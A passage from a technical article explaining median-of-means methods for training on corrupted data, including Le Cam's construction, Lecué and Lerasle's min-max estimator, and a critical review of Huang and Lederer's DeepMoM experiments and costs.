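To prove this, suppose first that f̂ beats f*. Then f̂ is on the list for f*, so the distance between them is at most C(f*). Otherwise f* beats f̂ and is on the list for f̂, so the distance is at most C(f̂), which is no larger than C(f*) because f̂ has the smallest radius.

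The proof doesn't use probability, so the guarantee holds for any data, however corrupted. But it is useful only if C(f*) is small. If outliers make a very distant model beat f*, the guarantee allows a very large error.

Ordinary training is a special case of this construction. If the test subtracts one model's average loss from the other's, the model with the lowest average loss beats all the others, so its radius is zero and the construction chooses it.

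Statisticians also use Le Cam's name for the two-point method, which proves a lower bound on every estimator's error. The earlier argument about two insurers, whose records an adversary could make identical although their average claims differed, is an example. The construction above, by contrast, produces an estimator and an upper bound on its error.

### Median-of-means as the test

In Lecué and Lerasle's version, the analyst subtracts the average loss of g from the average loss of f on each block. T(g, f) is the median of these differences.

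For example, suppose eleven observations equal 2 and one equals 100, and the analyst compares the guesses 10 and 2 under squared loss. The guess 10 has a loss of 64 on each of the eleven and 8,100 on the outlier, for an average of about 734. The guess 2 has no loss on the eleven and 9,604 on the outlier, for an average of about 800. The guess 10 therefore has the lower average loss.

We now divide the observations into four blocks of three. On each of the three blocks without the outlier, the loss for 10 is 64 higher than the loss for 2. On the block with the outlier, it is about 459 lower. The median of the four differences is 64, so 2 beats 10.

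When the candidates are single numbers and the loss is squared, pairwise tests always lead back to the ordinary median-of-means estimate, as Lecué and Lerasle show. For models with inputs, the tests can give a different answer from a single score. Here are the average losses of three invented models on three blocks:

| Block | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
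| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Median | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Model C has the lowest median loss. But B has a lower loss than C on two of the three blocks, and the median difference is 2 in B's favour, so B beats C. In the same way, A beats B by 1 and C beats A by 3. Every model loses to one of the others, so there is no unbeaten model for the analyst to pick.

Suppose the distance is 1 between A and B, 5 between A and C, and 6 between B and C. A loses to C, so its radius is 5. B loses to A, so its radius is 1. C loses to B, so its radius is 6. The construction chooses B because it has the smallest radius.

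Comparing two models block by block also removes noise that affects both. Suppose the noise in the answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictions of two good models differ by 0.1. With blocks of 100 examples, each model's average squared loss varies between blocks with a standard deviation of about 0.14, mainly because some blocks contain noisier examples. These examples raise both losses by nearly the same amount, so the difference between the losses has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. Subtracting one model's overall average loss from the other's gives the same benefit, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences. This isn't generally true of medians, and the two models' median losses may even come from different blocks.

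### How close the chosen model is to the best one

The guarantee depends on how far a model can be from f* and still beat it. Take a rival g whose predictions are all higher than those of f* by d. Write ζ for the noise, y − f*(x), and suppose that it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. On one example, the squared loss of g minus that of f* is

(ζ − d)² − ζ² = d² − 2dζ

The rival's loss is therefore higher by d² on average. Over a block of m examples, the average difference varies around d² with a standard deviation of 2dσ/√m. The median of the block averages is rarely off by more than twice this amount, by the bound in the previous section. The rival is then unlikely to beat f* unless

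4dσ/√m ≥ d², or equivalently d ≤ 4σ/√m

With k blocks, m is n/k, so the squared distance d² is at most 16σ²k/n. Because k must be more than twice the number of outliers, this limit grows in proportion to the corruption rate ε.

The full proof has to cover all rivals at once, and it becomes harder as the set of candidates grows richer. Lecué and Lerasle obtain a bound of the form

squared distance from f* ≤ constant × max(usual rate, ε)

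The usual rate is the best squared error that any method can guarantee on clean data with well-behaved noise. For a linear model with 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is about 100/10,000, or 0.01. Up to about 100 outliers do not change the bound's order of magnitude, while 500 outliers raise the bound to about 0.05. These figures ignore the constant.

The informative samples must be independent, but they can come from different distributions if their averages and variances are similar in the ways that matter for comparing models. The noise must meet a condition slightly stronger than having finite variance.

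Another condition excludes candidate models that agree with f* on almost all inputs but differ greatly on a few. Models with backdoors fit this description, so the bound gives little protection against them if the set of candidates is flexible enough to contain them.

### Sparse regression

Lecué and Lerasle apply their bound to linear models with p inputs, of which only s affect the answer. The standard method for this problem is the LASSO, which minimises the average squared loss plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to zero. With noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible squared error is of the order

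σ² · s · log(ep/s) / n

where e is about 2.718. For 500 inputs of which 10 matter, s · log(ep/s) is about 49, so the error depends much more on the 10 relevant inputs than on the other 490.

The median-of-means version, MOM-LASSO, reaches this rate even with on the order of s · log(ep/s) outliers. In the example, that is 49 times a constant the theorem does not specify. MOM-LASSO's probability of failure falls exponentially as s · log(ep/s) grows. With the same kind of heavy-tailed noise, the known bound on the ordinary LASSO's probability of failure falls only as a power of n, and a single outlier can ruin its estimate.

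### Tournaments

Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, had already used median-of-means to compare models in pairs. They wanted a method that works with heavy-tailed data, where ordinary training performs well only on the few datasets that contain almost no misleading values. For linear regression on such data with p inputs, ordinary least squares achieves an error of order σ√(p/n) only with some constant probability. Their tournament achieves the same error with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially in p.

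In Le Cam's terms, the tournament requires a known upper limit r on the radius of f*. Any candidate with a radius of at most r is a champion, and the proof above shows that every champion is within r of f*. Le Cam's choice, the model with the smallest radius, is always one of the champions.

Unlike Le Cam's choice, a tournament requires the analyst to know r, which usually depends on something unknown, such as how many inputs matter. Lecué and Lerasle also extend the results to data with outliers, whereas Lugosi and Mendelson assume that all samples come from the same distribution.

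Neither method is practical. Finding a single radius would require comparing one model with every other candidate, and there are infinitely many candidates even among linear models with two coefficients.

### The min-max version

Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, replace the radius with a quantity that a computer can approximate. They measure each model by its worst defeat, which is the largest margin by which any rival beats it, and choose the model whose worst defeat is smallest:

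minimise over f: the maximum over g of T(g, f)

In the three-model example, the worst defeats are 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so this method also chooses B. It doesn't use distances between models. With only one block, it is the same as ordinary training, because the strongest rival is then always the model with the lowest average loss.

A model ties with itself, so its worst defeat is never below zero. If the computer finds a model whose worst defeat is close to zero, no rival beats it by much and the search can stop.

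The min-max method has the same kind of error bound as Le Cam's construction, but the theorem's constants are very large. The theorem covers corruption rates of at most 1/768, or 0.13%. It requires about 5,800 blocks of at least 96 examples each, or more than 550,000 examples, to keep the stated probability of failure below 5%. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the error grows with ε than of how well the method works on a typical data set.

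Lecué and Lerasle rely on simulations for evidence on smaller data sets. They used 200 observations with 500 inputs, of which 10 mattered, and replaced up to 15% of the data with outliers whose recorded answer was 10,000. The ordinary LASSO broke down with a single outlier, while the min-max version was much more resistant. However, such extreme outliers are the easiest for a median to exclude.

### Training on the median block

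The computer searches for the min-max solution by training two models at once, the candidate f and its rival g. It repeats these steps:

1. Shuffle the data and divide them into k blocks.
2. On each block, compute the average loss of f minus the average loss of g, and find the block with the median difference.
3. Change the parameters of f slightly to lower its loss on that block.
4. Shuffle again, find the new median block, and change g to lower its own loss there.

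The rival affects the training of f only through the choice of block. The update is then an ordinary training step on that block, which is a small part of the data.

In the example with eleven 2s and one 100, let f be 10 and g be 2. The median difference of 64 comes from a block that contains only 2s. The slope of the squared loss of f on this block is 2 × (10 − 2) = 16, so a step of 0.25 times the slope moves f from 10 to 6. Ordinary training on all twelve observations would move f slightly upwards, towards their average of 10.2.

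Shuffling matters because the median block changes as the models change. If the blocks stay the same throughout training, the two models can settle at a point that looks like a solution for one block even though a better one exists elsewhere. In the simulations, the error fell faster and more smoothly with random blocks than with fixed blocks, where it jumped whenever a different block became the median.

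*Robust classification via MOM minimization* (Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu, 2018) describes a simpler classification method that does not compare the model with a rival. At each step, the algorithm shuffles the data, finds the block on which the current model has its median loss, and lowers the loss on that block. This amounts to minimising the single score described at the start of the section.

Outliers would do little harm if training minimised the number of mistakes, because one example can add at most one mistake. But minimising mistakes directly is computationally infeasible even for simple classifiers, so developers use losses without an upper limit, such as cross-entropy.

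The researchers tested the simpler method on 600 points from two overlapping groups, plus 30 outliers. The outliers were far away, on the side of one group, but had the other group's label. Ordinary logistic regression drew a poor boundary between the groups. The median-block version, with 120 blocks, was much more accurate on clean test data.

The simpler method has weaker theoretical guarantees. In classification with p inputs, its proven error bound shrinks as √(p/n), whereas the best methods can achieve p/n under favourable conditions. According to the 2017 paper on the min-max version, minimising a single median-of-means score cannot reach the faster rates. But the simpler method did seem to reach them in simulations by Lecué and colleagues, so the practical advantage of comparing each model with a rival is unclear.

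### Using the blocks to find outliers

The algorithm also scores each example by the number of times it was in the median block. A block with an extreme outlier usually has an extreme average and so is not the median, so outliers get low scores. In one simulation of the min-max version, Lecué and Lerasle found that all four outliers had a score of zero.

This works only if the computer shuffles the data. With fixed blocks, an outlier and the good examples in its block would all get the same score.

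The score reflects how much an example disturbs the task. A point far from all the others, but on the correct side of the boundary between two classes, would not stand out. Removing unusual points before training ignores the difference between unusual and disruptive points, and can bias the result because some extreme values are genuine. A low score doesn't prove that an example is wrong, because a rare but correct case may also have an unusually high loss.

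Finding mild outliers takes many more blocks than making good predictions. Lecué and colleagues tested the method on both tasks using 17,898 radio signals, some of which came from pulsars, a rare type of star. Classification worked best with 10 blocks, but the method found a significant number of outliers only with about 1,000. With 1,000 blocks, each block has only about 18 signals, so one slightly odd signal can noticeably change its block's average. The same signal would hardly change the average of a block of 1,790, the approximate size when there are 10 blocks.

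Using more blocks also takes more steps, because each step uses only one block. With 1,000 blocks, an example is in the median block once every 1,000 steps on average, so the researchers ran 20,000 steps to bring the average score to 20. They do not recommend the method for finding outliers in much larger data sets.

### Choosing the number of blocks from the data

The best number of blocks depends on the number of outliers, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Lecué and Lerasle solve this problem in theory with Lepski's method. For each number of blocks, the analyst calculates a region that should contain the best model. Fewer blocks give a smaller region, but outliers can more easily move it to the wrong place.

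A commuter estimating an average journey time might get these regions:

| Number of blocks | Estimate in minutes | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 28 to 36 |
| 36 | 31 | 28 to 34 |
| 16 | 33 | 31 to 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 59 to 61 |

The commuter starts with the most blocks and works down as long as all the regions so far share a value. The first three regions all contain the values from 31 to 34, but the fourth does not overlap with them. The commuter therefore stops at 16 blocks and chooses any value from 31 to 34.

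To see why this is safe, suppose that 16 blocks are enough to outvote the outliers. Then the regions for 16 or more blocks very probably all contain the true average, so they share a value and the procedure does not stop before it reaches 16. If it continues to fewer blocks, the chosen value must still lie in the region for 16, as does the true average, so the error is at most that region's width, 4 minutes. The commuter does about as well as someone who knew from the start that 16 blocks were enough. For sparse regression, the same technique removes the need to know how many inputs matter.

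The sizes of the regions depend on quantities that analysts seldom know, such as the variance of the noise. Lecué and Lerasle therefore suggest a form of cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training. They divide the data into five parts, train on four and calculate the median-of-means loss on the fifth, since the held-out data may also contain outliers that would make an ordinary average unreliable. They repeat this for each part and choose the number of blocks that gives the lowest median of the five results.

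In their simulations, this method chose more blocks as the number of outliers grew. With few outliers and light tails, it chose one or very few blocks, which makes the procedure nearly the same as ordinary training. They have not proved that it always works this well.

### Where the theory assumes convexity

The error bounds for tournaments, Le Cam's construction and the min-max version all assume that the set of candidate models is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models' predictions also gives a model in the set. Linear models have this property.

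Convexity ensures that a model at distance d from the best one has a risk at least d² higher, so the test can distinguish them. Suppose the only candidates are "always predict 0" and "always predict 10", and the true average is 4.99. The first is better, but its risk is only 0.2 lower, although the squared distance between the two is 100. A little noise could make the test choose the wrong one. If the set also contained every number in between, the best candidate would be 4.99, and the test would clearly favor it over both 0 and 10.

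Lugosi and Mendelson note that their results still apply to a non-convex set of models when the data come from a model in the set plus symmetric noise that is independent of the inputs.

The algorithms need a different kind of convexity. Lecué and colleagues prove that the simpler median-block method converges, under several conditions, to the parameters with the lowest median-of-means loss averaged over all possible shuffles. Their proof assumes that the loss on each example is a convex function of the parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and that small changes to the parameters almost never change which block is the median. The evidence that the two-model algorithm finds the min-max solution comes from simulations.

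Neural networks generally have neither kind of convexity. Averaging the predictions of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size can compute, and a network's loss can have many local minima. Huang and Lederer's DeepMoM applies the min-max comparison to networks even though the guarantees of these theorems don't apply there.

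## DeepMoM: training a neural network on the median block

DeepMoM is a method for training neural networks on data that may contain outliers. It trains two networks side by side and updates each only on the block of data where the difference between their losses is the median. Huang and Lederer proposed it in 2021 and published their article in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2023.

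DeepMoM adapts the min-max method of Lecué and Lerasle, but the method's guarantees for convex sets of models don't carry over, so the support for DeepMoM is mainly experimental.

### The estimator

DeepMoM uses the standard losses inside each block, squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification, and relies on the median across blocks to exclude the bad samples. Huang and Lederer argue that replacing these losses with more robust ones makes poorer use of the good samples.

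Suppose the data consist of k blocks of m samples each. For two networks with parameters θ and φ, the loss difference on block Bⱼ is

Dⱼ(θ, φ) = (1/m) · Σ over i in Bⱼ of [L(g_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) − L(g_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)]

The DeepMoM estimate is the θ that solves

minimise over θ: the maximum over φ of median{D₁(θ, φ), …, D_k(θ, φ)}

If k is even, the method takes the lower of the two middle differences, so the median always belongs to an actual block. The algorithm needs this because it trains on that block.

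### One training step

The algorithm follows the two-model search for the min-max solution, with two differences. Each round uses only a random batch of the data, and the algorithm keeps the same blocks for the second network's update. Starting with two networks of the same design, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples. Huang and Lederer use 15% of the data.
2. Split the batch into k blocks.
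3. Compute both networks' average loss on each block, subtract the second from the first, and find the block with the median difference.
4. Change the first network's parameters slightly to lower its loss on that block.
5. Find the median block again, using the updated first network, and change the second network's parameters slightly to raise the median difference.

Raising the difference in step 5 lowers the second network's loss, because that loss is subtracted. The algorithm printed in the 2021 paper subtracts the gradient in this step instead of adding it, which would make the second network worse each time. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes an upward step.

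Training ends after 20,000 rounds, or earlier if a step moves a network's parameters by a total distance of 0.01 or less.

For example, suppose two networks predict how many loaves a bakery will sell each day. A batch of six days is split into three blocks, and someone has typed 400 instead of 40 for one of the days.

| Block | Recorded sales | First network | Second network | Difference in average squared loss |
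|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30 | 23, 31 | 21, 32 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |
| 2 | 25, 400 | 26, 43 | 26, 38 | 63,725 − 65,522.5 = −1,797.5 |
| 3 | 35, 28 | 39, 30 | 36, 31 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The first network has the lower average loss over the whole batch, but only because its prediction of 43 is slightly closer to the mistyped value. The median difference is 2.5, so the second network does better in the comparison and the first network trains on block 1. Both of the first network's predictions for that block are too high, so the training step lowers them. Ordinary training on all six days would raise the predictions towards 400.

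With squared loss, the difference on a single example is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁) · (2y − f₁ − f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two predictions. A recorded answer y that is far from both predictions therefore magnifies any disagreement between the networks. But if the networks agreed exactly on the mistyped day, it would add nothing to the difference, and block 2 could become the median block.

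Wrong labels in classification stand out less. The two networks' cross-entropy losses differ by log(p₂/p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they give to the recorded label. If both networks give a wrong label a probability of 0.1%, each has a loss of 6.9, but the difference is zero.

The formal definition also assumes fixed blocks of the whole training set, while the algorithm draws a new batch and new blocks in every round. In practice, most blocks are sure to be clean only if there are more than twice as many blocks as outliers in the batch. A batch of 150 with 25% outliers contains about 38 of them, so it needs more than about 75 blocks.

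### Simulated regression

In the regression experiments, Huang and Lederer generated data from a network with random parameters and tested how well other networks could learn it. In the first of three settings, each data set had 1,000 examples with 50 inputs each. The networks had five hidden layers of 50 units each, or about 12,800 parameters. They trained the networks on half of the examples and averaged the errors over 20 data sets.

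The experiments compared DeepMoM with training on squared error, absolute error and Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large mistakes. Test error is the average squared distance between the trained network's output and the true network's output, so noise in the test answers doesn't affect it. The table gives each error as a multiple of DeepMoM's error on uncorrupted data.

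| Corruption, first setting | DeepMoM | Absolute error | Huber loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 5% of outputs far too high | 1.22 | 12.09 | 7.36 | 17.42 |
| 15% of outputs far too high | 1.48 | 26.81 | 33.69 | 72.21 |
| 25% of outputs far too high | 2.47 | 80.34 | 68.76 | 121.58 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, milder | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.93 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, extreme | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
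| 25% of inputs disturbed | 1.37 | 1.66 | 1.90 | 1.75 |

When the corrupted outputs were far too high, DeepMoM also had much lower error than training with squared error in the other two settings. With 25% of outputs corrupted, DeepMoM's error was 2.06 in the second setting and 1.95 in the third, compared with 229.14 and 82.56 for squared error.

Absolute error may have done poorly because the networks had about 25 parameters for every training example, enough to memorise the outliers. A network that fits every example exactly has no loss under any of the three alternatives, so changing the loss may not help it much. With unlimited data, minimising absolute error would mean learning the median answer for each input. If a quarter of the answers were far too high, this median would be the 67th percentile of the good answers, which is a small mistake. If memorisation explains the poor results,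 DeepMoM has a real advantage because it can avoid training on most of the outliers.

The rows on heavy-tailed noise are a weaker test. Training on squared error gave an error of only 1.83 under the extreme version, slightly less than under the milder one, even though the extreme noise follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has infinite variance and should damage such training badly. The noise was probably small compared with the outputs. In the second setting, Huber loss had a lower error than DeepMoM under the extreme noise (1.81 against 1.99), although DeepMoM won in all settings according to the table's caption.

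The disturbed inputs did little harm to any method. Huang and Lederer scaled the clean inputs so that a typical value was about 0.03, then added disturbances with a standard deviation of 1. This put the disturbed inputs far from the clean ones, so a flexible network could fit them without much change to its predictions for ordinary inputs. The ice-cream seller's thermometer poses a different problem because it makes every reading slightly wrong.

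### How much of the advantage comes from tuning

In the regression experiments, Huang and Lederer trained DeepMoM with seven different numbers of blocks, from 1 to 121, and reported the lowest of the seven test errors. They chose among six thresholds for Huber loss in the same way, but squared error and absolute error had only a single setting each. A developer could not choose this way, because the test error was calculated from the true function, which is unknown in practice.

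The best of several attempts looks good partly by chance. If all seven block numbers were equally good and their errors varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10%, the lowest error would on average be about 14% below the true level. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 2.47 and 121.58, but it could matter for the heavy-tailed noise and the disturbed inputs, where the gaps are much smaller.

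The results without corruption are also suspicious. Huang and Lederer write that DeepMoM, squared error and Huber loss behaved very similarly on uncorrupted data, but in their tables squared error did 1.6 to 3.6 times as badly as DeepMoM. With one block, DeepMoM's estimator is the same as ordinary training, and the noise in these data followed a bell curve, which suits squared error. There were no outliers to exclude, so the difference must come from something else, such as the selection by test error or the way the algorithm trains.

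The stopping rule may be part of the reason. When a block contains only one or two examples, the network may already predict them well. The next step is then tiny and training ends, even if the network still predicts other examples badly. A step based on a whole batch is less likely to be tiny by chance. DeepMoM may therefore stop earlier than ordinary training, and stopping early is a known way to limit memorisation.

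A simple control would be to run the same algorithm but pick the block at random. If this version did as well, the gain would come from small blocks and early stopping instead of the median. Huang and Lederer don't report such an experiment, nor do they report which numbers of blocks worked best or what learning rates they used.

### Five spirals with wrong labels

For classification, Huang and Lederer generated 1,000 points in a plane, arranged in five interleaved spirals, one per class. They took half of the points for training, gave some of these the label of another class, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 150 units on them.

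| Wrong labels | DeepMoM | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 15% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| 25% | 85.6% | 73.2% |

When they disturbed the inputs instead, DeepMoM and cross-entropy tied at 95.6% with both 5% and 15% of the points affected. With 25% affected, DeepMoM reached 93.8% and cross-entropy 90.2%.

Even with 25% wrong labels, the right label is by far the most common in each spiral, so the calculation used for the CIFAR images predicts no loss of accuracy with unlimited data. The ordinary network seems to have memorised its training labels. Its accuracy was 73.2%, close to the 75% of labels that were right. A network that gave each test point the label of its nearest training neighbour would also be right about as often as the training labels are, apart from some mistakes between the spirals.

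DeepMoM's gain of 12.4 points at this level is harder to explain with median-of-means theory, because Huang and Lederer used at most 11 blocks. If a batch had 150 points, the smallest blocks had about 13. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a block of 13 has a 2% chance of containing no wrong label. If the batch was instead 15% of the training half, the smallest blocks had six points, and the chance was about 18%. Either way, most blocks contained wrong labels, so the median could not exclude those blocks.

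The median block may still contain fewer wrong labels than average, or less harmful ones. The gain could also come from the small, irregular steps, which make memorisation harder. Training on a randomly chosen block would again help distinguish these explanations.

Huang and Lederer chose the number of blocks by test accuracy here too. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with a single test set of 500 points, so these results probably come from one data set instead of an average over many. The gap of 12.4 percentage points equals 62 test points, which is too many to be explained by the choice of test points, but another training run might give a different gap.

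### Cancer types from microRNA

Huang and Lederer also tested DeepMoM, without adding any corruption, on real data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of tumour samples. Each of the 2,597 samples had measurements of 1,881 microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes. The task was to identify which of seven cancer types each sample came from.

DeepMoM reached 91.49% accuracy, compared with 78.12% for a network trained with cross-entropy. DeepMoM misclassified about 221 samples and the ordinary network about 568. Two versions of logistic regression reached 78.78% and 84.37%. This time, the researchers chose the number of blocks by cross-validation, as a developer could, but they used the whole data set, including the samples later used for testing. They tuned the logistic models similarly, choosing from 300 penalty strengths.

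Other researchers have got much better results from ordinary methods on similar data. Cheerla and Gevaert (2017), in *MicroRNA based Pan-Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment Recommendation*, reported 97.2% accuracy on 21 cancers from TCGA. In *Automatic discovery of 100-miRNA signature for cancer classification using ensemble feature selection*, logistic regression reached 92.4% and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached 93.6%. These models used only 100 microRNAs and had to distinguish more cancer types than Huang and Lederer's did.

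The comparison is not exact, because the samples and their preparation differ, and choosing 100 useful microRNAs in advance can help a model. Still, an accuracy of 78% on seven types looks low for this kind of data, so the alternatives to DeepMoM were probably weak.

Huang and Lederer attribute DeepMoM's success to the heavy tails that earlier research had found in parts of the TCGA data. But they don't know which samples are outliers, if any, so the experiment can't show that DeepMoM avoided them. A few very abundant microRNAs can also dominate the inputs of any network. Analysts often take logarithms of the measurements to reduce this dominance, and it would be useful to know how much of DeepMoM's advantage remains after that step.

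DeepMoM's forerunner had less dramatic results on real data. Lecué and colleagues tested their median-block methods on heavy-tailed data sets, and the methods performed about as well as the best competing method on each one.

### Comparisons the paper leaves out

The spiral experiment compared DeepMoM only with ordinary cross-entropy. Huang and Lederer cite several methods designed for wrong labels, including ones that correct the loss for label noise, but did not test any of them. The experiment therefore shows that DeepMoM can beat unprotected training, but not whether it beats methods designed for wrong labels.

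The DeepMoM paper leaves defences against adversarial attacks out of its comparison. It argues that these defences target specific attacks on specific systems, whereas DeepMoM makes training more robust in general. According to the paper, the defences would therefore perform badly on random corruption, and including them would be misleading.

Leaving out defences against evasion is reasonable, because there is little reason to expect them to handle wrong answers in the training data. Leaving out defences against poisoning is harder to justify, because they deal with bad training samples, as DeepMoM does. Huang and Lederer don't test whether these defences perform badly on random corruption.

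Huang and Lederer's framework allows for an adversary, since it assumes nothing about where the outliers come from. De Juan and Mazuelas give error bounds for median-of-means under strong contamination, but only for estimating a single average. Huang and Lederer suggest that DeepMoM could also be useful against attacks, but leave this to later work.

DeepMoM may not stop a backdoor. Suppose an attacker plants a few examples with a trigger, and both networks handle them about equally well. The planted examples would then barely change the loss differences of their blocks, so these blocks would become the median as often as any others, and the networks would train on the planted examples at the usual rate. In the experiment with 250 planted documents, such examples were far too rare for most blocks to contain one, but a clean majority doesn't help if the clean blocks have about the same loss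 differences as the others.

The experiments also leave out convenience sampling, where every block would share the same bias. All the simulated errors affect separate examples or add independent noise.

### What the convergence result covers

Huang and Lederer give one mathematical result about the algorithm, which is that it converges if some parameters make the objective, the median loss difference, equal to zero. Read literally, this condition always holds, because two identical networks have a loss difference of zero on every block. But they call it the assumption of a perfect fit, so they presumably mean that some network has zero loss on every training example.

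A network that fits corrupted data perfectly also reproduces all the wrong answers, so the condition describes a case where memorisation is possible. Even if the algorithm converges in that case, the result doesn't show that it ends up close to the true function. The proof is one sentence citing two earlier works on optimisation.

The researchers also plot the training loss at a corruption rate of 25% to illustrate convergence. That run used only five blocks, so with a batch of 300, each block held 60 examples, about 15 of them outliers. The plot is therefore evidence about optimisation, but not about whether the median keeps outliers out.

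Such gaps are common in the field. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that very few works have considered how outliers affect whether training algorithms converge, and analyses convergence with arbitrary outliers. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) proves convergence for a related approach, which takes the median of several examples' gradients instead of picking a block by its loss. The proof covers heavy-tailed noise under which training on the average gradient does not converge.

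*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) proves error bounds for the type of network that Huang and Lederer used, when trained with Huber loss or quantile loss, a generalisation of absolute error. The bound for quantile loss holds even if the answers have infinite variance, and DeepMoM has no comparable bound.

### Computing cost

DeepMoM has to compute losses on a whole batch but computes the gradient on only one block of it. Suppose computing the losses takes one unit of compute per example and computing the gradient takes two more, a common rule of thumb. An ordinary step then takes three units per example.

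In each round, DeepMoM computes both networks' losses on all k blocks, then computes the first network's losses again after its update. For blocks of m examples, this costs 3km units. The two gradients, each on one block, add 4m. The total is

(3k + 4) · m

An ordinary step on m examples takes 3m units of computation. With ten blocks, a DeepMoM round therefore takes 34/3, or about 11, times as much computation as an ordinary step on the same amount of data. An ordinary step on the whole batch takes nearly as much computation as a DeepMoM round, but it trains the network on ten times as many examples.

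DeepMoM also needs memory for a second network, and choosing the number of blocks multiplies the training time, because ten-fold cross-validation over seven candidate values takes 70 training runs. This is practical for the networks in the simulations, which had about 5,000 to 24,000 parameters, but hardly for a model that takes weeks to train. Huang and Lederer see no obstacle to using DeepMoM with other designs, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition, but they did not test any.

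### Rare examples that are correct

The median can also exclude good data. Lecué and Lerasle detect outliers by how seldom they appear in the median block, but a rare, valid example with an unusual loss difference would seldom appear there either.

Suppose 2% of the patients in a medical data set have a rare disease, and the two networks have very different losses on them. With blocks of ten patients, about 18% of the blocks contain at least one of them. Those blocks have extreme differences in loss, so they rarely become the median, and the networks rarely train on the disease. The networks then stay bad at recognising it, which can keep the differences extreme.

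With 50 records per block, about 64% of the blocks contain a patient with the disease, so taking the median no longer excludes such patients. But blocks that large would also fail to exclude typing errors in 2% of the records, because the method can't distinguish a rare disease from an error that is just as common.

This neglect is not inevitable, because the comparison uses the difference between the two networks' losses. If both networks are equally bad at recognising the disease, patients who have it do not make a block extreme. Huang and Lederer report only overall errors and accuracies, so their results do not show how DeepMoM treats rare cases, such as the smallest class in the cancer data, which made up 7% of the samples. A developer could use Lecué and Lerasle's outlier scores to find neglected examples and have someone inspect them.

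### Replications and related uses

No independent replication of the DeepMoM experiments appears to have been published as of October 2026, though one may exist under a title that doesn't mention the method. Huang and Lederer have released their R code for both the simulations and the cancer data, so others could rerun the experiments and add the missing controls.

Later papers mention DeepMoM as related work, but there is no clear case of anyone using it to train a network in practice. Researchers have used median-of-means in other kinds of training, apparently without building on DeepMoM. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) applies median-of-means to imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. Ordinary training failed drastically when some demonstrations were bad, so the method replaces the average loss with a median-of-means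 estimate.

*Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) applies the same idea to gradients. The method splits each batch into chunks, averages the gradient within each chunk and uses the medoid, the chunk average closest to the others overall. Like DeepMoM, it takes each step from a single block of data, but it needs only one network. The paper compares it with two versions of median-of-means for gradients on an artificial function of 400 variables, a much simpler problem than training a neural network.

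## Other methods for training on corrupted data and what each assumes

DeepMoM protects a network by choosing which block of data to train on. Other methods limit each sample's influence, adjust for label error rates, or discard suspicious samples one at a time. Some, like DeepMoM, divide the data into groups but combine them differently.

### Losses that limit each sample's pull

With squared loss, a sample pulls on the network in proportion to its error. The Huber loss puts a ceiling on this pull. If a is the recorded answer minus the prediction, and the developer picks a threshold κ, the loss is

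h(a) = a²/2 if |a| ≤ κ, and κ · |a| − κ²/2 if |a| > κ

The slope of the Huber loss equals the error a when the error is small, and never exceeds κ in size. In the bakery example, the first network predicted 43 loaves for a day recorded as 400, an error of 357. That day pulls 119 times as hard as a day with an error of 3 under squared loss, but less than twice as hard under Huber loss with κ = 5. Absolute error gives every error the same pull.

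Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, proved a guarantee for networks trained with losses of this kind. With probability at least 1 − t,

loss of the trained network ≤ loss of the best network + A · κ · (B^(D+1) · (D + 1) · s_x + s_y) / (t · √n)

Here D is the number of hidden layers, B limits the size of each layer's weights, s_x and s_y are the typical sizes of the inputs and the noise, and A is an unspecified constant. The inputs and the noise need only have finite variance. The extra term shrinks as the amount of data grows, but it can be large for deep networks. With five hidden layers, the factor B^(D+1) · (D + 1) is 6 if B is 1 and 384 if B is 2.

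However, both sides of the bound measure the loss on new data with the same corruption as the training data. If 5% of the training answers are far too high, the theorem describes how well the network predicts answers of which 5% are far too high. It doesn't bound the network's distance from the true function. The theorem also assumes independent samples, which rules out an adversary who inspects the data before corrupting it.

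Huber loss limits the pull of a wrong answer but not of a wrong input. In a linear model, a sample's pull on a coefficient is the slope of the loss times the input. If someone types an input of 31 as 3,100, the sample can pull 100 times as hard as a correct one, even though Huber loss caps the slope. Lecué and colleagues give this weakness as a reason to use median-of-means. Lederer's bound allows for corrupted inputs if they are not too large. If 1% of the inputs are corrupted, their variance can be about 100 times that of the clean inputs without changing the order of the bound.

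### Robust losses for wrong labels

Generalised cross-entropy applies the same idea to classification. If the network gives the recorded label a probability p, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

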